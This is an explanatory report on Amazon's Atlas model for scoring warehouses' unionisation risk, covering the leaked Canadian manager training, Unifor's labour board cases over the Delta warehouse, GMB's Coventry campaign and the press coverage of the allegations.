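# Reactions to the Amazon Atlas union-surveillance allegations

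## What the Atlas documents say and how they became public

Atlas is a computer model that Amazon uses to estimate how likely the workers at each of its sites are to form a union, strike or take other collective action. It scores each site from 100 to 900 and places it in one of five risk bands. The public knows about Atlas from training material for Amazon managers in Canada, which became public in a legal dispute between the company and Unifor, the private-sector union that represents workers at Amazon's YVR2 warehouse in Delta, British Columbia. Journalists began writing about the material in June 2026, and the reports that named Atlas followed in September and October. Unifor, the British union GMB, several writers, lawyers and Amazon have all responded, and much of what they disagree about depends on how the model works.

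*How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026) recounts some of Amazon's long record of resisting unions. Workers at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island, New York, voted for a union in 2022. Amazon has refused to bargain with them, even after the US National Labor Relations Board ordered it to in April 2026. After workers at a warehouse in Laval, Quebec, tried to unionise, Amazon closed that site and then shut down all its operations in the province.

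### From complaints to a score

Amazon calls Atlas "a labour risk framework" in its training material, which says the system evaluates "emerging workforce issues" and "internal or external labour threats", among other things. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026), an article for the American news site Truthout, gives the fullest account of how Atlas works. Amazon feeds "hundreds of data points" into the model. Many are ordinary personnel records, such as completed training courses, length of employment, turnover, and injuries ranging from first-aid cases to serious ones. Others are the local minimum wage and other economic conditions, the temperature inside and outside the building, and how close the site is to another workplace with union activity. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026), an article for the British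 site openDemocracy, adds earlier industrial action to the list.

An employer would keep most of those records anyway, and heat, injuries and turnover are plausible causes of discontent. Amazon's use of what workers write is more contentious. It takes comments from Voice of the Associate, its internal electronic board for comments and complaints ("associate" is the company's word for a warehouse worker). It also takes answers to "Connections", the questions that appear daily on workers' screens. Fong reports that machine learning models analyse these answers before managers receive a summary. Amazon also includes posts from outside forums, including Reddit. It says the purpose is to understand "the tenor of the discussion at the site level".

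Atlas picks out recurring phrases and "common keywords" from this text. It also records how many other workers responded to a comment and whether they upvoted it or reacted positively, negatively or neutrally. Complaints with more upvotes presumably count for more. The results let managers do what Amazon calls a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion" and "look around corners to identify developing themes". Rosenblum and Breese both reasonably describe Atlas as AI, but the functions described here don't require a large language model. Spotting keywords and sorting reactions by tone are techniques much older than today's chatbots.

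In *Amazon's Organizing Map*, the journalist Press (2026) describes a summary in the file of three months of Voice of the Associate comments, which were predominantly negative in every region Amazon tracked. In 60 percent of the North American regions, the leading subject was treatment by process assistants, the hourly workers who help direct other workers. Amazon's summary mentions "favoritism, disrespect, and unprofessional/rude treatment". If comments are mostly negative everywhere, a negative tone cannot by itself distinguish a restive warehouse from a quiet one. Amazon would also have to look at what workers complain about, how many complain, and whether the complaints are increasing.

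Managers supply a different kind of input. When they detect organising activity they record it as an "employee relations event", and each event receives a severity score. Amazon puts these in the "high severity" class:

- employees signing union cards
- a delegation of workers taking demands to management
- protests
- sickouts, in which workers call in sick together
- work stoppages

The first item involves union cards, forms on which workers ask a union to represent them. A union with enough signed cards can apply for certification, the Canadian term for gaining the legal right to bargain for a workforce. Amazon grades card signing alongside a stoppage even though signing a card need not delay any parcels. This suggests that "severity" measures how close a site is to having a union as well as how much work the company loses.

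Atlas combines all this into what Amazon calls a "Labour Continuity Score", or labour score. Scores run from 100, the most alarming, to 900, the calmest, and Amazon tells its managers that higher is "better". The scores fall into five tiers. In Tier 1, "future activity is imminent". According to Fong, Tier 2 covers scores between 200 and 300 and holds the "high risk" sites that Amazon expects to reach Tier 1 eventually. Tier 3 is for sites where the company thinks labour activity is possible, and Tier 5 is for sites with "no immediate perceived risk".

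According to Fong, the forecasting model moves sites in and out of Tiers 2 to 5, while Tier 1 is for sites where workers are already signing cards or a campaign is already running. Press reads the document the same way, but most of the later coverage leaves this detail out. So despite the word "imminent", a Tier 1 listing is largely a record of what managers had already noticed, and the forecasting starts at Tier 2. Breese describes all five tiers as bands of the score, which makes the whole list sound like prediction. Amazon's warehouse near Coventry, BHX4, is in Tier 1, and Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports that the entry refers to an "active organising campaign". Workers there had been striking since January 2023, so Amazon would have known about the campaign without a forecast.

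Amazon writes that the tiers can "inform staffing decisions", resource planning, "standard actions" and who is responsible for a site, in order to "mitigate risks to Amazon labour structure". Rosenblum reports that Amazon's employee relations staff concentrate on Tiers 1 and 2.

### A sorting centre on Staten Island

At LDJ5, a sortation centre across the street from JFK8, workers sort packages for onward delivery. Amazon placed the site in Tier 1. The spreadsheet Rosenblum describes lists its workers' leading concerns as "bathroom breaks, equipment, rest breaks, leadership/management, temperature". According to a note, "internal activists", meaning people employed at the site, were organising. Amazon also compared the site's figures month by month and marked the result "Risk Increase" in a bright red box.

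It is possible to guess where most of this came from. The list of grievances appears to be comments that the text analysis reduced to themes. Temperature probably entered twice, as a complaint and as a reading from the building. JFK8, which held a union vote in 2022, would have counted as a nearby workplace with union activity. The note about activists most likely came from managers, since keyword counts alone would hardly establish that a site's own employees were behind a campaign. The red box marks a change for the worse over the months compared, but it doesn't show whether the site started from a low level or a high one.

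A manager could use that row of the spreadsheet to fix the bathroom breaks, or to predict which grievances the organisers would raise next and prepare a response. The row is therefore equally compatible with Amazon's statement that Atlas exists to show where workers need support and with its critics' belief that Atlas is really meant to prepare managers for organisers' complaints.

LDJ5 was one of 16 sites in Tier 1. Two were in the United Kingdom and 14 in the United States and Canada, including Unifor's warehouse in Delta. Rosenblum reports that the spreadsheet rated the threat at four of the 16 high enough to justify sending a "rapid response" team, a group of staff who travel to sites where workers are organising. Press describes one such team's visit to Delta in February 2024, when managers from elsewhere in Canada and the US spoke to workers one by one and employees who were off work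 received phone calls presented as "wellness checks". Amazon said the team was there to identify and address workplace concerns.

The table lists entries that reporters have described in some detail. The Teamsters, who appear in it twice, are a large American union that has made Amazon a major target.

| Site | Place | Tier | What Amazon recorded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDJ5 | Staten Island, New York | 1 | Breaks, equipment, management, temperature; "internal activists" | Rosenblum |
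| SWF1 | Rock Tavern, New York | 1 | Pay, time off in bad weather, too few harnesses, scanners and batteries; Teamsters and a group called SWF1United | Press |
| DDT6 | Pontiac, Michigan | 1 | Safety and leadership; an attempt to collect cards, involving the Teamsters | Press |
| KSBD | San Bernardino, California | 1 | Pay, management, safety culture; "Internal Activists" | Press |
| BHX4 | Near Coventry, England | 1 | Active organising campaign | Novara Media |
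| EMA4 | Sutton Coldfield, England | 1 | Earlier strike action | Novara Media |
| DJT6 | Riverside, California | 2 | Required speed of shelving and picking goods; labour score of 223 | Press |
| DIL3 | Chicago, Illinois | 2 | Favouritism by managers | Press |
| BHM1 | Bessemer, Alabama | 2 | Weekly shifts and attendance | Press |
| SOR3 | Portland | 2 | Women's restrooms | Press |
| SNJ1 | Woodland Park, New Jersey | 2 | Music playlists and noise | Press |

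The Tier 2 grievances are ordinary workplace complaints, such as irritation over restrooms or playlists. Amazon seems to assume that when many workers share such a complaint and it persists, it is an early stage of a process that ends in a union card drive.

### Slides for Canadian managers

Sagan (2026), in *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity*, an article for the Canadian business site The Logic, describes four internal training documents that Amazon appears to have made for managers in British Columbia and elsewhere in Canada. Atlas begins on page 19 of the combined file, in what Breese calls an appendix. More than 100 further pages cover how managers should behave when a union appears.

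Two acronyms organise that advice. TIPS stands for threaten, interrogate, promise and spy, the four things a manager must not do during a union drive. FORE stands for facts, opinions, rules and experience, which a manager may share. According to one slide that Press quotes, a manager who overhears workers planning a union meeting at the local Applebee's, a restaurant chain, should not suddenly decide to eat there for the first time. The slides also explain that the law differs by province. In Alberta and Ontario, where employers have more freedom to speak against unions, Amazon tells managers it expects them to pass on its opinion that unions are not the best choice for its employees.

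Press notes that managers can be more aggressive where the law gives employers more room to campaign against unions. Fong thinks it nearly certain that Amazon's training in such places encourages this. The provincial differences make that a reasonable guess, but the file doesn't confirm it, since its slides are the Canadian ones.

The file became public through Unifor, although some reports speak loosely of a court releasing it. Amazon had to hand documents over to the union and to the British Columbia Labour Relations Board (BCLRB), the tribunal that rules on union disputes in the province. In May 2026 the board refused to let Unifor use the four training documents as evidence because the union's original complaints had not mentioned training. The ruling did not decide whether Atlas is lawful. Fong writes that the parties had produced the documents in public hearings, that no order sealed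 them, and that Unifor gave them to him. Truthout also got them from Unifor. Unifor is a party to the dispute, which would matter more if Amazon contested the file's authenticity. Amazon's published replies instead defend its conduct and dispute how reporters have characterised Atlas.

The age of the material is a bigger problem. The site data date from 2024, so the list of 16 reflects Amazon's worries about two years before anyone outside the company read it. Amazon described Atlas in the present tense when it answered openDemocracy in October 2026, so the model evidently still exists. The 2024 file can't show whether the model still has the same inputs and tiers, or which warehouses would be at the top today.

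A training deck also does not establish how good the forecasts were. The case of DJT6 in Riverside looks impressive, since it had the lowest score of any Tier 2 site in the file, and Press notes that workers there have since walked out three times, most recently on 2 September 2026. But one case proves little, and testing Atlas would require knowing what happened afterwards at every Tier 2 site and how often workers walked out at sites that Atlas had placed in Tiers 3 to 5. Some of the other entries would have been easy to write without a model. Bessemer, for example, had already held two union elections, both of which the union lost, before Amazon compiled the data.

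Even a full list of outcomes would not be enough to judge the forecasts, because Amazon uses the tiers to decide where to act. If Atlas flags a warehouse, the company sends people to talk to the workers, and no union forms, the forecast looks like a false alarm, although it may have been correct and the intervention may have worked. Telling these cases apart would require records of what Amazon did at each site and when. Press reports Fong's point that the documents do not show how the company deploys its employee relations staff in response to the risks it identifies. The rapid response notes for four sites come closest to linking a rating to an action.

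### The order of the reports

Nearly everything written about Atlas relies on this one file. Fong, Rosenblum, Breese and Novara Media all link to the same online copy, and Fong and Rosenblum are colleagues at the Center for Work and Democracy. When several outlets give the same count of Tier 1 sites, they are therefore repeating the file's figure, not independently confirming it.

Sagan's article of 1 June 2026 came first. It described the charts of Tier 1 and Tier 2 sites, Amazon's attention to negative messages on its feedback platform and on Reddit, and Delta's place in Tier 1. It did not use the name Atlas, and it presented the story as mainly about manager training. It included most of the facts that later caused alarm about AI, but it expressed little of that alarm.

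Coverage resumed in September. Fong's article *How Amazon Busts Unions, in Its Own Words* (2026) first appeared on 14 September in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. Press's article, published two days later, looked more closely at individual warehouses and suggested that unions treat Amazon's list as a guide to where to organise. Rosenblum's article, published by Truthout on 30 September, was the one that focused on Atlas itself and explained its inputs at length. Two other left-wing sites reprinted the text unchanged, the Real News Network on 1 October and the Canadian site Socialist Project on 5 October.

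The story reached the technology press on 8 October, when TechRadar published *Amazon accused of using 'Orwellian' AI-powered union surveillance system* (Collins, 2026). The longer version of the headline places the system at sites "in Canada, the UK, and around the world". Rosenblum had also written of sites around the world, though the Tier 1 list covers three countries.

Breese's report for openDemocracy, published on 16 October, covered the two British warehouses and included interviews from the Coventry site. It also included a reply from Amazon about Atlas. Truthout had asked for one but not received it. Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, published its own account on 19 October, which repeated Amazon's reply and a lawyer's comment from openDemocracy and added a statement from GMB.

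## Unifor's response

Unifor had been fighting Amazon over its warehouse in Delta for about three years when the first article on the training documents appeared. The union tried to use the documents as evidence, but the BCLRB refused to admit them. Unifor then made its case in the press, mostly through its organising director, Justin Gniposky, who commented on the documents in June and September 2026. His remarks were short and harsh. Some of the best evidence for them comes from the board's rulings on what Amazon did at Delta, which don't depend on the documents.

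### Certification without a vote

Unifor began organising at YVR2 in early 2023 and applied for certification on 21 May 2024. The German technology site heise explains in *Canadian Labor Department strongly criticizes Amazon.com* that in British Columbia, 45 percent of employees must sign cards before the board will hold a vote, and the union must then win a majority. An employer can push a union below the 45 percent threshold by hiring more people. For example, a union with 450 cards at a warehouse of 1,000 workers has exactly enough for a vote, but if the employer hires another 200 people, the same cards represent only 37.5 percent of the staff.

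The British Columbia Labour Relations Board found on 10 July 2025 (2025 BCLRB 131) that Amazon had hired people it didn't need at YVR2 to dilute support for Unifor, and had run a "lengthy and pervasive anti-union campaign". According to heise, Amazon put more managers on the floor, supervised work more closely, met and phoned workers individually, and displayed anti-union messages on posters and screens. Working conditions also suddenly became less harsh.

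Workers had voted by then, but the board did not count the ballots because it did not believe a vote held in those circumstances could show what employees wanted. Instead, it certified Unifor directly, a step known as remedial certification. Canadian Lawyer's *BC labour board’s certification of Amazon union represents rare move for province* reports 13 such orders between 2014 and 2024, five of them in 2022.

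Amazon appealed within the board and lost. The appeal decision, 2025 BCLRB 155, upheld the board's July finding about the staff list, though it is sometimes treated as the source of that finding. The panel agreed that Amazon had increased its hiring "in order to thwart the union's certification application", as quoted in CKPG Today's *Amazon’s bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers’ unionization rejected* (2025). The panel also rejected Amazon's argument that free speech protected the campaign. Amazon then challenged the certification in the Supreme Court of British Columbia.

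Rosenblum describes YVR2 as the second Amazon site in North America to gain certification, after JFK8 on Staten Island. It was at least the third, because the warehouse in Laval, Quebec, gained certification in 2024. The Canadian news site The Maple makes a similar mistake when it calls the Delta workers the first Amazon warehouse employees in Canada to win certification, though the same article later describes how the Laval workers unionised. The confusion is understandable, since Amazon had closed all its Quebec warehouses, including Laval, by the time the board certified Unifor. Workers in Delta therefore knew that a certified Amazon warehouse in Canada could close. Amazon attributed the closures to operational considerations, while labour organisations widely condemned them as retaliation.

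### The argument over the documents

The next dispute was about pay. Amazon had raised wages at YVR2 every autumn, by $1.20 an hour in 2022, $1.30 in 2023 and $1.50 in 2024. In September 2025 it told workers there that they would get no increase. That same week, Unifor was holding meetings in the warehouse that the board had ordered Amazon to allow and pay for. At a warehouse in nearby New Westminster, Amazon promised raises of $2.05 for one grade of worker and $2.85 for another.

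Amazon said a "statutory freeze" on changes to pay and conditions prevented it from raising wages. In its complaint of 26 September 2025, Unifor argued that the annual rise was part of the existing conditions, so withholding it changed them. Unifor pointed out that Amazon had still given the rise in 2024, while the certification application was pending. The board ruled for the union in February 2026, and The Maple expected the decision to cost Amazon more than $1 million in back pay.

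In that complaint Unifor also alleged that "anti-union animus", or hostility to the union, had motivated Amazon. Motive can be important in a labour case because an employer may have an ordinary business reason for a decision that happens to hurt a union. A tribunal will often have to infer the real reason from the surrounding facts.

Unifor had other complaints before the board, accusing Amazon of disobeying the board's orders and displaying anti-union messages on internal systems. At the hearings on these complaints, the union tried to introduce the four training documents and question an Amazon witness about them. According to Sagan, Unifor said the documents could help the board judge whether animus lay behind the conduct it was complaining about, while Amazon called them "legally irrelevant" because none of the complaints concerned the training of managers. The board agreed with Amazon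 in May 2026.

The union's reasoning was partly sound. If a company ranks its warehouses by the risk of unionization and coaches managers on how to argue against a union, it is easier to believe that the company acted against a particular union on purpose. But general training is weak evidence of why Amazon displayed a particular message in Delta. The board had also already found that Amazon ran a long campaign against Unifor, so further evidence of the company's attitude would probably have added little.

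The May ruling concerned only the scope of those complaints, so it did not decide whether the training or Atlas was legal. A complaint about Atlas would raise different questions, such as whether the model interferes with workers' right to organise, and the board would need evidence of how managers in British Columbia use the scores.

After the ruling, Unifor could no longer question an Amazon witness about the Atlas file in those hearings. A witness might have explained who sees the tier lists, what happens when a site moves up, and whether managers at YVR2 received the training. The public argument about these matters has instead relied on the slides and on short statements to reporters.

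### Gniposky's charges and Amazon's rules for managers

Gniposky told Sagan in June that the ruling was "concerning" and that Unifor might ask the board to reconsider it. He said Amazon was training people "how to manipulate, harass workers into making a specific choice", namely that they don't need a union. Amazon replied that it had followed the law.

The TIPS rules in the documents prohibit threats, interrogation, promises and spying, which covers some of the most obvious kinds of harassment. In Fong's examples from the slides, a manager must not say that anyone who mentions a union will be fired, or offer a worker a promotion to process assistant in exchange for the name of whoever is behind the organising. Gniposky's word "harass" is therefore hard to support from the text of the training alone.

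"Manipulate" is easier to defend. Amazon gives managers a script for one-to-one conversations and tells them to avoid sounding scripted. It tells them to acknowledge and validate a worker's emotions, and the stated purpose is to "reduce the emotional person's resistance to logic". It also tells them to spend little effort on people who will never change their minds and to look for "informal leaders", workers who influence their colleagues. Amazon suggests that these workers can be "leveraged" to pass on facts about the union and the company.

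Fong notices that much of this training mirrors what union organisers learn in their own workshops. Organisers also look for influential workers and prepare for difficult conversations, so the techniques alone don't make the training sinister. The important difference is the manager's power over the worker's job. Politely declining to discuss a union with an organiser risks an awkward moment, but a worker who declines to discuss it with a manager may wonder how that will affect the next promotion round.

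Some of the advice also comes close to conduct that Amazon prohibits. Managers may not interrogate workers or spy on them, but Amazon asks them to interact often with informal leaders in the hope that those workers will volunteer useful information. Amazon also bars managers from making threats, yet according to Fong the training lists overtime, transfers, promotion and the company's "open door" policy among the things a union could take away. Amazon would presumably call this information about a contract's possible effects, but a worker who hears it from the person responsible for their shifts could reasonably take it as a warning.

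Gniposky's complaint of "fear mongering" was about a similar passage. In a section headed "Facts to Utilize", Amazon describes what a union could do with the personal details on a membership card, including sending people who may not work at Amazon to an employee's home. Gniposky said Unifor's campaign had not involved this. Unions do sometimes visit workers at home, so the passage may be accurate about unions in general but misleading about the Delta campaign.

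Whether managers followed the rules matters more than any of these passages. At YVR2, the board found closer supervision and telephone calls to individual workers, which fit the word "harass" better than anything in the slides. It also found that Amazon had relaxed working conditions and offered other incentives during the campaign. Yet TIPS forbids promises, and another part of the training forbids changing work rules during a union drive. The slides don't show the reason for this discrepancy. Managers may have ignored their training, received it too late, or followed different instructions from above.

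A manager could also obey TIPS and still break the law. According to heise, the 2025 appeal panel held that an employer in British Columbia had to remain neutral once the union had formally started the certification process. The FORE part of the training largely teaches managers to cast doubt on unions. If the panel's rule is as broad as that summary suggests, following some of this advice after a union applies could be illegal.

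Gniposky's statement to Truthout in September went further than his remarks in June. He said the documents confirmed what workers had been telling Unifor for years, that Amazon "sees workers as property" and treats their right to unionise as "a threat to be managed and then eliminated". The phrase "a threat to be managed" is close to Amazon's own language, since the company describes Atlas as a "labour risk framework" for evaluating "threats". Gniposky is inferring that Amazon wants to eliminate the right to unionise, though the Delta rulings and the closures in Quebec give him reasons to. His remark about property is rhetoric, and nothing reported from the file resembles it.

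Gniposky criticized Amazon's whole approach to unions and treated Atlas as another example of it. Neither statement contains a specific objection to the model. He did not say, for instance, that Amazon should stop using comments from its internal boards or that it should disclose each site's score.

### Arbitration and a first contract

Unifor and Amazon were also failing to agree on a contract during the argument over the documents. Sagan dates the start of bargaining to October 2025, while Rosenblum and The Maple give December. Unifor (2025) announced on 23 October that it had filed the papers to begin negotiations, and King (2026), in *Amazon Workers In B.C. Have Made Labour History*, counts ten bargaining sessions between December and February. The parties therefore opened the process in October and began meeting in December.

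Unifor asked for mediation in February. The mediator, Mark Brown, concluded that Amazon had caused the deadlock. Amazon wanted the union to permanently give up any right to challenge production rates through the grievance procedure, the formal process for disputing management decisions. It told Brown that it would "never" move from that position. This was a large demand because the required pace of work is one of the main things a warehouse union might want to contest.

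In his report for the BC Labour Relations Board, Brown relied on a 1993 decision called Yarrow Lodge. Under that decision, the breakdown in bargaining must result from certain kinds of conduct before the board imposes a contract, and the board generally does not intervene when the parties simply disagree over terms. On 4 August 2026 the board's associate chair, Andres Barker, ordered binding arbitration. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *BC labour board strips Amazon of lockout right, orders arbitration*, Barker found that Amazon's anti-union campaign and its later breach of the wage rules had undermined Unifor's ability to reach a deal. He added that remedial certification should not automatically lead to arbitration. He rejected Amazon's arguments that the parties needed more time and that losing the right to lock workers out violated its freedom of association.

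The arbitrator, James Dorsey, set the terms of a three-year contract on 13 November. Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026) says the contract covers 800 workers and will raise hourly pay to $29 by the end of its term, with up to 18 weeks' severance and an extra week of holiday for people with ten years' service. King, who had copies of the award and the contract, describes a more mixed result, with some provisions improving conditions and others preserving what workers already had.

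The contract may not last, because some employees have applied to remove Unifor as their representative. Workers have voted on the application, but the board has sealed the ballots. In a complaint dated 7 August, Unifor challenged the vote and named a social media account that had urged workers to leave the union. The Tyee (2026) reports that the account denied any link to Amazon's management. It also quotes Sharma, an opponent of the union, who called Amazon "a very friendly environment" with good benefits. The board's decision is difficult because workers could sincerely oppose a union even after an employer has broken the law.

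Doorey (2026) writes in *The Odyssey* that the board could dismiss the application because Amazon's unlawful conduct had tainted it, which would leave the contract in force. If the board instead counted the ballots and found a majority against Unifor, the union would lose its certification and the contract would be void. ABC News reports in *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026) that Amazon has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to suspend the contract until the application is resolved.

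Unifor has said little about Atlas since September. Its announcement of the contract does not mention the model or the training documents, and its *Amazon workers head into peak season with a union contract* (2026), published on 27 November, leads with the contract and the pressure of holiday work. The union has also started a campaign at Amazon warehouses around Toronto. The training may matter more to Unifor there than the scores do, because Ontario is one of the provinces where Amazon expects managers to speak against unions.

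## GMB, the Coventry workers and the word "Orwellian"

GMB responded to the reports about Atlas with a statement titled "Urgent questions for Amazon". According to Novara Media, the British union accused Amazon of using "Orwellian" AI tools to spy on workers. GMB organiser Rachel Fagan said workers deserved to work "free of the fear of excessive surveillance". She added that if Amazon was using "Atlas or similar AI-fuelled systems in the UK", the British public deserved to know.

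GMB's first question was therefore whether Amazon used Atlas in Britain. The training file shows that it did in 2024, because Amazon's list put its warehouses near Coventry and in Sutton Coldfield in Tier 1. The file doesn't show how many other British sites had scores or whether Amazon fed British workers' comments into the model. The slides describing the inputs were for Canadian managers, and Amazon may use different data elsewhere.

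Fagan sounded more certain when Breese interviewed her for openDemocracy. She said it was "quite clear from these documents" that Amazon was monitoring the two sites for union activity. Amazon's description of Atlas supports her, since it lists "labour union targets" among the things the model evaluates. She also said that everyone knew Amazon was "heavy on surveillance" but that "this becomes more personal". That last claim is harder to reconcile with a model that scores buildings. She may have meant that having a company analyse your complaints feels more personal than having it time your work.

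Her request for disclosure is still more specific than anything Unifor has asked for about Atlas. Amazon could meet it by publishing a list of the British sites it scores and the data it uses to score them.

### The Coventry strike and ballot

GMB had good reason to take the Coventry entry seriously, because it had come very close to winning there. In its account of the campaign, GMB says it has supported workers at Amazon's British sites for more than 12 years. Huck's *Amazon's surveillance culture is 'breaking' its workers* describes how a pay dispute sped up the campaign. In the summer of 2022, Amazon offered a rise of 50p an hour, while workers wanted to be paid £15 an hour. Staff were earning 8p more than the legal minimum while British inflation was at a 40-year high.

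In January 2023 Coventry workers held the first formal strike against Amazon in the UK. Huck reports that more than 310 staff were involved and that 98 percent of union members voted to walk out. By June 2024 they had been on strike for more than 30 days in total, according to the Coventry Telegraph's *Amazon workers to start voting in union recognition ballot* (2024).

GMB then sought recognition, the British equivalent of certification. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the government body that handles disputed recognition claims, supervised the ballot. Wolverhampton TUC's *GMB organising at Amazon* describes a month-long process covering more than 3,000 workers, including a vote at the warehouse. The process began in June 2024, and GMB lost in July by 28 votes. Breese reports that around 2,600 people took part, so the union won about 49.5 percent of the vote.

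Some accounts get the dates wrong. Breese puts the ballot six months after the January 2023 strike, but the gap was 18 months. Redman (2026), in *Amazon workers in coventry* in the student newspaper The Boar, dates the strike to January 2024. GMB caused some confusion in April 2024 when it announced that it had "won a formal recognition ballot", although it had only won the right to hold one.

### "Dirty tricks"

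GMB and Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and workers' rights, accuse Amazon of using "dirty tricks" to defeat the union. Most of their allegations were public before the vote. In *Amazon faces legal challenge over workers' rights revelations*, dated 26 April 2024, GMB said Amazon had tried to coerce staff into cancelling their union membership. Personnel Today reports that GMB brought an employment tribunal claim on behalf of five Coventry workers, and that managers had allegedly put up QR codes in warehouses which, when scanned, generated an email to the union cancelling the worker's membership.

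In the version of the statement carried by PublicNow (2024), Foxglove's director, Rosa Curling, also alleged that Amazon had pushed workers into anti-union seminars and was spending heavily to "flood the warehouse with new hires". In a GMB response to a Channel 4 documentary, Fagan likewise said Amazon had taken on thousands of people "just to side-step recognising GMB".

As at Delta, extra hiring could have diluted the union's support before it qualified for a ballot. It could also have affected the vote itself, because eligible new staff might have known little about the dispute or had little reason to support the union. With a margin of 28 votes, even a small group of them could have decided the result. The Canadian board's finding against Amazon makes GMB's allegation more believable, but it doesn't show why the company hired people in Coventry. Business growth or high turnover could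 also explain some of the recruitment there.

The tribunal case concerned the QR codes and similar pressure. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *‘Out of control’ Amazon UK accused of deploying QR codes* explains that British law forbids an employer from making a worker an offer whose sole or main purpose is to induce them not to belong to an independent union. The codes made it easier to leave GMB, but it is less clear that they counted as an "offer", since workers got nothing in return for resigning. GMB's lawyers would have had to persuade the tribunal that they did.

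Amazon says it respects workers' choice. Breese notes that the company had earlier said it does not try to stop anyone joining a union. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Amazon's Jennifer Kearney whether the company "basically" hated trade unions, she replied that it preferred to work directly with employees and that this had gone well during its 25 years in the UK. These statements describe Amazon's general attitude but don't explain why a company with no wish to discourage union membership would put up codes for cancelling it.

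A manager could use any of the alleged tactics, including printing QR codes, holding seminars and hiring extra staff, without a labour score from Atlas. No published part of the file connects the model to anything Amazon did during the ballot.

### Fagan on an uneven contest

Fagan argues more broadly that Amazon uses the technology to "outwit or manoeuvre workers that want to organise". She told Breese that nothing about the fight was "an even playing field", because Amazon has the wealth and the technology.

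Atlas could plausibly give the company this kind of advantage. An organiser in a large warehouse finds out what bothers people mostly by asking them, often during breaks or after a shift. Atlas shows Amazon the main complaints across a whole site at once. In a passage Rosenblum quotes, Amazon tells managers that this helps them "tailor strategic responses for addressing emerging risk". If broken scanners are the main grievance at a site, managers could replace them before an organiser has printed a leaflet about them.

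The workers would then have working scanners, which is a real benefit. Fagan would object that without a contract, Amazon can let conditions slip again once interest in the union fades. Her case is weakest at Coventry, where GMB was campaigning openly and Amazon could learn about the union's demands from the newspapers. It is stronger at warehouses where only a few people have started talking about a union and the company would not otherwise know.

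Atlas would still miss a lot. Redman describes a young Amazon worker at a meeting in Coventry who did not support the strikes at first but changed her mind after hearing about her colleagues' difficulties. Keyword analysis of a company board would not pick up such a conversation, though a manager who overheard it might report it.

Other technology in the warehouses may affect organising more directly. 404 Media's *Amazon’s AI Warehouses Isolate Workers and Hinder Union Organizing, New Report Finds* covers research by Fairwork, a team at Oxford University, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. The researchers interviewed employees at robotic Amazon warehouses in the UK and found that they felt more isolated, which made unionising harder. This supports Fagan's point about technology and power, although the cause is the layout of the work, not forecasting. Workers at Amazon's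 £500 million robotic warehouse in Sutton Coldfield have still managed to strike.

### Garfield Hylton and other workers

Garfield Hylton, 62, is a GMB member who receives goods at Amazon's Coventry warehouse and sends them on to other Amazon sites. Breese reports that Hylton had long known Amazon tracked every item he scanned, the seconds between scans and any time his scanner was inactive, and that the company used these records to set productivity targets. He hadn't known that Amazon also appeared to look for signs of dissent in social media posts and on its internal board. He learned about Atlas from GMB and spoke to openDemocracy soon afterwards.

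Hylton thinks the amount of data Amazon holds gives it far more power than its workers, who have only their own experience to defend themselves with. He objects mainly on democratic grounds, saying that workers should decide for themselves whether to unionise and that an employer that monitors them while they decide is "undermining a process deliberately and willfully".

Monitoring might undermine a free choice if workers who know that the company analyses their posts stop complaining or avoid anything that sounds sympathetic to a union. *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a briefing by the American privacy group EPIC, warns that surveillance can "chill" workers' willingness to act together. But Hylton had never heard of Atlas before October 2026, so fear of the model can't have influenced his vote or his colleagues' in 2024. It could affect a future ballot now that the story is out.

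Monitoring can also affect workers' choice about the union without anyone knowing about it. Managers can learn what workers are unhappy about and use it to argue against the union or send in more staff to do so. Whether this undermines the choice depends on what the managers then do. Hylton sets a strict standard, saying "the employer should not be interfering" at all. The appeal panel of British Columbia's labour board expected similar neutrality from Amazon after Unifor had applied for certification. By Hylton's standard, Amazon's conduct in Coventry would be wrong if even part of what GMB alleges is true, with or without Atlas.

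Hylton appears to be the only named Amazon warehouse worker who has responded to Atlas. His reaction is very limited evidence of what workers think at a company with warehouses in three countries on the list, and he is a union member who heard about the model from his union. Nobody has published a survey of Amazon workers about Atlas, and no comparable reaction is on record from a worker at Delta or any of the American sites.

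American workers have said a lot about other kinds of monitoring. HR Grapevine (2024) reported in May on a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, alleging that Amazon's "intrusive algorithms" and other controls interfered with workers' right to act together. Wendy Taylor, a packer at the STL8 warehouse, said the tracking made her feel she was in prison and made it hard to talk to colleagues about unsafe conditions. Amazon replied that the board had found nothing unlawful and had not yet investigated the charge.

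Redman interviewed two more American workers who visited Coventry in the summer of 2026. Galen Zavala Sherby, a delivery station worker, described cameras and a "time off task" system. Jonathan Rosenblum, a delivery driver who may be the same Jonathan Rosenblum who wrote for Truthout, said drivers receive a printout after each shift comparing their delivery times for some 250 to 350 packages with an algorithm's expected times. He said the van's camera system sometimes treats a sneeze or a glance at a road sign as a distraction. Taylor's complaint came two years before Atlas became public, and neither worker in Redman's article mentions the model. These accounts help explain why Atlas alarmed people but don't show how workers feel about it.

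A GMB survey of members in various sectors has a similar limit. It found that 48 percent said bosses were using AI to track them or their colleagues, while only 29 percent said their employer had introduced AI at all. The 48 percent may be a share only of those whose employers use AI. If it is a share of everyone surveyed, some members must have been reporting a suspicion.

### TechRadar's headline

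TechRadar published Collins's article on 8 October, eight days after Rosenblum's appeared in Truthout. The full headline begins with "This is a shocking revelation" and reports that Amazon was accused of deploying an "Orwellian" surveillance system. Both phrases are in quotation marks, but the headline doesn't attribute them to anyone.

"Orwellian" almost certainly came from GMB. Novara Media credits the word to the union, and TechRadar's mention of the UK suggests that GMB had issued its statement by 8 October. The union had already used the word about technology at work before the Atlas documents appeared. The Morning Star reported that GMB warned at one of its annual congresses that AI should not trap workers in an "Orwellian nightmare". In a poll GMB released at the time, about a third of 1,600 workers were worried about technology's effect on their wellbeing.

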